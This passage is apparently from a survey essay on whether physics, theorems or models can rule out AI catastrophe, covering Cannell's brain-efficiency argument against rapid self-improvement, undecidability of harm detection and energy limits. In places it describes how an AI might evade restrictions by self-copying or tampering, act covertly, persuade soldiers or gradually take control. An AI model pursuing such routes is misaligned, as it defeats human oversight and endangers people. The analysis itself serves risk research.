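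Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the good behaviour of today's chatbots because, they say, developers trained these systems to sound friendly, so friendly words reveal little about what is inside. Barnett and colleagues answer that a colleague who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but most people would want specific evidence before believing it. However, people know a great deal about why colleagues bring cookies, and nobody has repeatedly selected those colleagues for appearing generous. A chatbot's friendly behaviour should still count as some evidence that it is safe, but how much depends on how likely an unsafe system would be to behave the same way.

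The two sides disagree most about whether people will get to practice. Barnett and colleagues reject Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people get only one attempt, because they see no sharp line between an AI too weak to kill everyone and one strong enough to do it. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They argue that AI systems will spend time in that middle range and that developers will be able to find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by comparing AI systems to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers when fully grown whether they grew quickly or slowly. Slow progress gives developers time to learn, but that helps only if weaker AI systems show how stronger ones will behave.

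*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay published online in 2026, makes a more radical objection, which applies to optimists as well. It defines a canonical probability as one on which all reasonable scientific frameworks agree once they have the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical because new observations of the asteroid's orbit bring everyone to the same answer. The essay claims that the probability of AI catastrophe is not canonical, because a framework that predicts doom and one that predicts safety both fit everything that has happened so far. If both make the evidence equally likely, Bayes' rule leaves everyone's odds between them unchanged.

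The same evidence could even push people further apart. Suppose an AI finds many unknown security flaws in software. Some people would raise their estimate of the risk because they see this as proof that AI abilities are outrunning control, while others would lower theirs because they see it as a warning that will lead governments to act. The essay recommends that people who disagree settle in advance which events would have to come before a catastrophe and which way each event should move their estimates.

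A reader replied that inhabitants of a planet never hit by a large meteor could still work out what one would do to them. There is also plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, which are the subjects the two sides argue about. The essay's author answered that astronomers agree on the mechanism of an impact, while people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism.

The reader has the stronger argument, because the two frameworks are unlikely to fit all the evidence exactly equally well. If 20 independent pieces of evidence all favour the same framework, and each is only 1.2 times as likely under it as under the other, even odds become about 38 to 1. The essay also claims that a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't change anyone's mind. That might be true if nobody built a superintelligence in that time, but if people built many with today's methods and lived alongside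 them for that long, Yudkowsky and Soares would plainly have been wrong. The essay does explain why estimates can stay far apart for a long time when the available evidence is weak or people disagree about which way it points.

It also argues that no program can always recognise a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential, because a recovery might come after the program stops. A forecast with a date and an observable outcome, such as everyone being dead by 2050, avoids this problem.

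### Theorems about guarantees

A second candidate for a single constraint comes from computer science. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. Their proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

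Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program is harmful. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful. Assuming that running T does no harm in itself, the new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so the procedure would also reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so a perfect harm detector can't exist.

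This is a real impossibility proof with the simple structure that critics attribute to such proofs, but it rules out only a detector that works for all programs. Safe programs could still exist, and particular programs could still be proved safe. For example, a program that prints one word and then ends clearly halts, although no method can decide for every program whether it halts. A cautious developer could use an imperfect checker that returns "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and run only the programs marked safe. The theorem doesn't address whether such a checker could ever approve a useful superintelligence, which remains an open question.

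The theorem does not make failure probable either. The same reasoning shows that no general procedure can identify every harmless program, so the theorem is as much an obstacle to proving that an AI is dangerous as to proving that it is safe. It also applies to ordinary software, most of which harms nobody. Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, a forecaster of catastrophe must still show how likely control is to fail.

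### What an informative model would need

A mathematical model might provide what counting and undecidability can't. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what such a model would have to include. They studied a hypothesis they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, that virtually any goal specification, "pursued to the extreme", would lead to human extinction. It is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, or on whether an AI could ever pursue a goal to that extreme.

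Their method starts with an example in which Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because it points at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can test Bob's argument only if it includes the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time, though it may be inaccurate in other ways.

The argument for extinction is that people will describe their values imperfectly, that an AI with a misdescribed goal will have reasons to disrupt its surroundings, that extreme disruption kills people, and that a powerful enough AI will get round any restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues derive four conditions from it:

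- Ideas such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic elements of the model. A game in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" is useless.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcome in the model must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way round restrictions. It might influence other agents, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are part of its environment, or exploit something its designers didn't know about.

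The model's builder must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. The real world meets every condition except this last one, which simple textbook problems meet while failing most of the others. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that no model simple enough to solve will meet them all. Experiments could replace theory, but they might require building the systems people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to show whether the risk is real. They leave some hope that researchers could split the question into smaller problems and study those separately.

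If they are right, nobody should expect a proof of Yudkowsky and Soares's general claim soon, and refuting it with a model of how AI systems behave would face the same difficulty. But their conditions apply to models that test this kind of argument for extinction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't need a model of everything a bomb might do, because the same energy balance applies to burning air however it starts. An argument from a physical limit on what any AI could do, whatever its goals, wouldn't have to represent human values or the AI's strategy.

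## Whether energy limits can rule out an AI catastrophe

Every AI system runs on hardware that uses electricity and gives off heat, so energy might set a physical limit on what AI can do. The best-known candidate for such a limit is the minimum energy needed to erase information.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

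kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 kelvins) this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 0.018 electronvolts. A device that uses one watt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second.

Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy because of the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 is always 0 after erasure, so two possible states have become one. Under the second law, the total number of possible states can't shrink, so the surroundings must gain some, which they do by taking up heat. A "reversible" computer, which never discards information, could in principle avoid this minimum, but nobody has built a practical one.

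In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the engineer Jacob Cannell estimated that today's chips use about 10⁻¹³ joules to send a bit along a millimetre of wiring, some 35 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing it. The laws of physics don't require any of this energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the blogger DaemonicSigil, points out that a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

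Steven Byrnes, a physicist, explains the waste in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry a bit down a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use (500/0.7)², or about 500,000, times as much energy as they need. Byrnes describes several possible remedies, such as a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

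### Cannell's case against a sudden leap

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. If so, that limit would allow an AI to think far better than people do on the same power. Cannell replied that the brain is already close to the limit for any conventional computer.

Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second at its synapses, the connections between neurons, on about 10 watts. That is roughly 600,000 electronvolts per operation. A millionfold reduction would leave less than 1 electronvolt, which he thinks is far too little. At 0.1 electronvolts, a bit comes out wrong about one time in 100, and he says a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt. He also treats each synapse as an analogue multiplier, which needs about 100,000 charged particles to be as precise as an 8-bit number.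 He puts the minimum power for the brain's synapses at 0.1 to 1 watt, and for its wiring at about the same. By those figures, the brain uses between 5 and 50 times the minimum.

In April 2023 Cannell used this estimate against Yudkowsky's forecast in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI of roughly human ability improving itself to the capability of a whole civilisation within days or hours. Cannell argues that the improvement would have to come from more efficient hardware, better software or more chips. He thinks the brain's efficiency leaves little room for more efficient hardware. He doubts that much better software exists, because evolution and human researchers both arrived at neural networks. New chips take months or years to make, so the AI would have to take over existing ones.

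In 2023 Cannell put the world's supply of high-end GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems, at under a million. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they can do about 10²⁶ a day. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and he assumes that each further level of ability takes ten times more. If an AI controlled every GPU, the training times would be:

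| Operations to train a human-level AI | First level above human | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 10²⁴ | 2.4 hours | 1 day | 10 days |

Cannell writes that with the lower estimate an AI might get three levels above human in a week, though these rounded figures give about eleven days. He considers even that unlikely, because the AI would have to hack or rent nearly all the world's GPUs, and training spread across the planet would have to work almost as well as training in one place. If it didn't, each level could take 10 to 100 times longer.

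Cannell doesn't claim to have ruled out foom, which he calls "possible but unlikely". But he compares his work to the calculations about igniting the atmosphere. He told critics that his task was like checking whether an upcoming bomb test was dangerous, which didn't require showing that no future technology could ever start such a fire. That makes his argument more like Bethe's than like the energy balance. Bethe's argument needed checking again for each improved bomb, and Cannell's limit needs checking again whenever the supply of chips grows.

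Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had been growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, it grows 12-fold in three years. Using Cannell's higher estimate of the computation needed for training, the first level above human would then take about 20 hours instead of ten days. Cannell expected chips to improve, but he argued that people would also be using better AI by then, so an AI would need a bigger leap to overpower them. He also argued that every year without foom is evidence against it, but that evidence is weak for any year in which nobody had yet built the human-level system that is supposed to start the process.

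### Objections to the physics

DaemonicSigil argues that Cannell's minimum energies reflect engineering limits rather than thermodynamic ones. A computer may need 1 electronvolt to hold a bit reliably, but physics requires it to lose only about 0.02 electronvolts when it erases the bit, because it could recover the rest. It also doesn't have to use analogue multiplication. DaemonicSigil estimates that the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version.

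Cannell answered that only a reversible computer could recover the energy, and that hardly anyone is working on those. His limit was for conventional computers, and he agreed that he should have been more careful to say so. This matters if anyone uses his limit as an impossibility bound, because Landauer's limit applies to every machine that erases bits, while Cannell's depends on nobody finding a practical alternative to the usual designs. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age similarly depended on heat having no faster way out than conduction.

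Another critic, spxtr, tested Cannell's figure for wires on an ordinary coaxial cable. A 100-metre cable fed one watt of signal delivers about 0.09 watts, enough to carry up to 160 billion bits a second. The heat lost is about 0.06 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's lowest figure was about 10. Cannell replied that he had meant the tiny, tightly packed wires inside chips and brains, and that a thick cable saves energy by taking up space. He took the similar energy use of wiring in brains and chips as a sign that both had reached a physical trade-off. But Byrnes gets nearly the same figure for chips just from the voltage that transistors need, so the similarity doesn't show that Cannell's explanation is right.

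Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was sympathetic to Cannell's ideas and had given a talk on them, organised a prize for checking them. He awarded it to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). Gietelink Oldenziel, who calls himself a layman on the subject, concluded that Cannell's model of wires was "likely invalid" but that many of his points about design trade-offs were sensible. Erdil later co-wrote the Mechanize essay against Yudkowsky and Soares, so a person can reject Cannell's physics without expecting doom.

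One commenter on the award raised a problem that would remain even if all of Cannell's energy figures were right. The figures put a limit on the energy per operation in the brain, but not on the number of operations a task requires. A person might take two minutes to multiply two long numbers, and a 10-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that time. An AI chip uses less than a trillionth of a joule for the same multiplication. Scientific reasoning may have no shortcut that large, but a limit on energy per operation can't rule one out. Cannell has a separate argument about software, which he admits is "softer and less quantitative".

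### With and without the limit

If Cannell is wrong about the physics, he can no longer assume that hardware has little room to improve, and an AI might eventually design chips that do far more with each watt. Manufacturing those chips would still take much longer than a few days, so his case against a leap within a week depends more on software and the supply of chips than on thermodynamics.

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional computer can do much more thinking per watt than a brain, a computer can still use more watts. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Cannell posted, replied that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another commenter pointed out that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries more passengers.

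By Cannell's own estimate, if researchers knew how the brain works, they could run a brain-like AI on ordinary GPUs with about 1 kilowatt, so a one-gigawatt power station could run a million of them. He also estimated that special hardware could run a brain-like design a thousand times faster than a brain on about 10 kilowatts. The same power station could run 100,000 of those, and at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each would cost a dollar an hour.

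He went further and wrote that the world could support billions of 1-kilowatt agents without dramatically increasing its power production. That is too optimistic, because just one billion agents would use more than a quarter of the world's electricity. But an AI might not need a billion copies to be dangerous.

A program can learn as efficiently as a brain and still learn much faster. Cannell calculates that the Go program AlphaZero reached the level of a human champion after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years. He takes this as evidence that the brain learns as much from each game as AlphaZero did. But AlphaZero took about 30 hours, so it learned nearly 3,000 times faster.

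An AI also doesn't obviously need to be millions of times better than a person to cause a catastrophe. Cannell describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, and says about ten times more computation over a lifetime of learning was enough to produce language. A reader of his second post objected that it "proves too much", because the same reasoning would seem to show that humans couldn't have become so much more capable than other animals; even if apes' brains are efficient too, that didn't protect apes from humans.

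Cannell himself doesn't think AI is safe. If it causes human extinction, he expects it to slowly out-compete people in the economy, and he expects AI systems that seek power to act covertly. The brain's efficiency is an argument against one fast route to catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out these slower ones.

### Machines that eat the biosphere

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, had already considered waste heat in another imagined disaster, in which microscopic machines consume living things to copy themselves until nothing is left. He asked how fast this could happen, assuming that the machines would use about 100 million joules per kilogram of material converted and that most of that energy would become heat.

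Suppose one machine weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and can copy itself in an hour. The dry mass of all life on Earth is about 10¹⁵ kilograms, so the machines would need only 100 doublings, or just over four days, to equal it. Half of that mass would be converted in the last hour. At Freitas's figure for the energy required, this would release heat about 80 times faster than the Earth receives energy from the Sun. Long before then, the swarm would be obvious and would probably have destroyed itself with its own heat.

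To stay hidden, the machines would have to spread much more slowly, because faster spread would produce more heat and make them easier to find. Freitas calculated that a swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, would take about 20 months to finish.

This limits how fast the machines could spread unnoticed, but it doesn't make the spread impossible. Freitas wrote that the most important restriction was "our determination and readiness to stop them". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, adds that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

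So the biosphere's safety would depend on people using the extra time. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance each month of finding and stopping the swarm. Over four days, their chance of success is about 0.7 percent. If the heat limit gives them 20 months instead, their chance rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, which still leaves a 36 percent chance of disaster.

### Power stations and chip factories

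The limits AI companies face are of this kind. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and would use about 945 in 2030. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, projected that the largest training run in 2030 would need between 4 and 16 gigawatts. New power lines and chip factories take years to build, so a shortage of either could slow AI progress and make it more expensive.

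It wouldn't set a ceiling on what AI can eventually do. If a training run needs a total energy E and the available power is W, the run takes at least

E / W

and halving the power doubles the time. A company can also spread the work over several sites or look for a cheaper method. The IEA's projection for 2030 is an average of about 108 gigawatts, whereas all the human brains on Earth use about 80 gigawatts at Cannell's 10 watts each. Data centres do plenty of work besides AI, and today's chips are much less efficient than Cannell's ideal, so this doesn't mean that AI will out-think humanity by 2030. It does mean that the total supply of energy is a poor reason to think it never could.

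The calculation about burning air also compared two rates, but in that case a shortfall would put the fire out. An AI project that gets less power keeps the progress it has already made and continues more slowly. A limit on its speed would stop it only if something undid that progress faster than the project could advance. People might do that by improving their defences or shutting down dangerous systems, but no one can work out from physics whether they will.

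Energy limits may help governments control who builds a superhuman AI. A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post argued that governments have some hope of doing this if any such AI needs at least 10 kilowatts. Another commenter had pointed out that one data-centre rack uses about that much, so governments would have a much better chance of controlling systems that need a gigawatt. A large power demand is hard to hide, and so would be the heat from Freitas's machines. Better software would weaken this safeguard by letting smaller sites do the same work.

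### What a real bound would have to show

A limit rules out a catastrophe only if every route to it needs more than the limit allows. If R is the amount of some resource that the cheapest route requires, and L is the most that an AI could ever obtain, the catastrophe is impossible when

R > L

Cannell and Freitas each calculate something else, which is how quickly one route could run.

A real energy bound for AI would need a minimum value of R that follows from a well-tested theory and holds for any software and hardware. Establishing one is very difficult because human brains show that human-level thinking is possible on about 10 watts, and small groups of people have seized control of whole countries. To exclude the same thing on a larger scale, someone would have to show that taking control of the world requires far more thinking than the world's power stations could support, and nobody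 has a theory of how much thinking it requires.

The bound would also have to cover routes that use little of the AI's own energy. A virus gets its energy from the people it infects. An AI that persuaded soldiers to act for it would be using weapons that others had built and fuelled. In a gradual loss of control, AI systems wouldn't need to overpower anyone. These routes may be unlikely, or blocked for other reasons, but a shortage of energy wouldn't block them.
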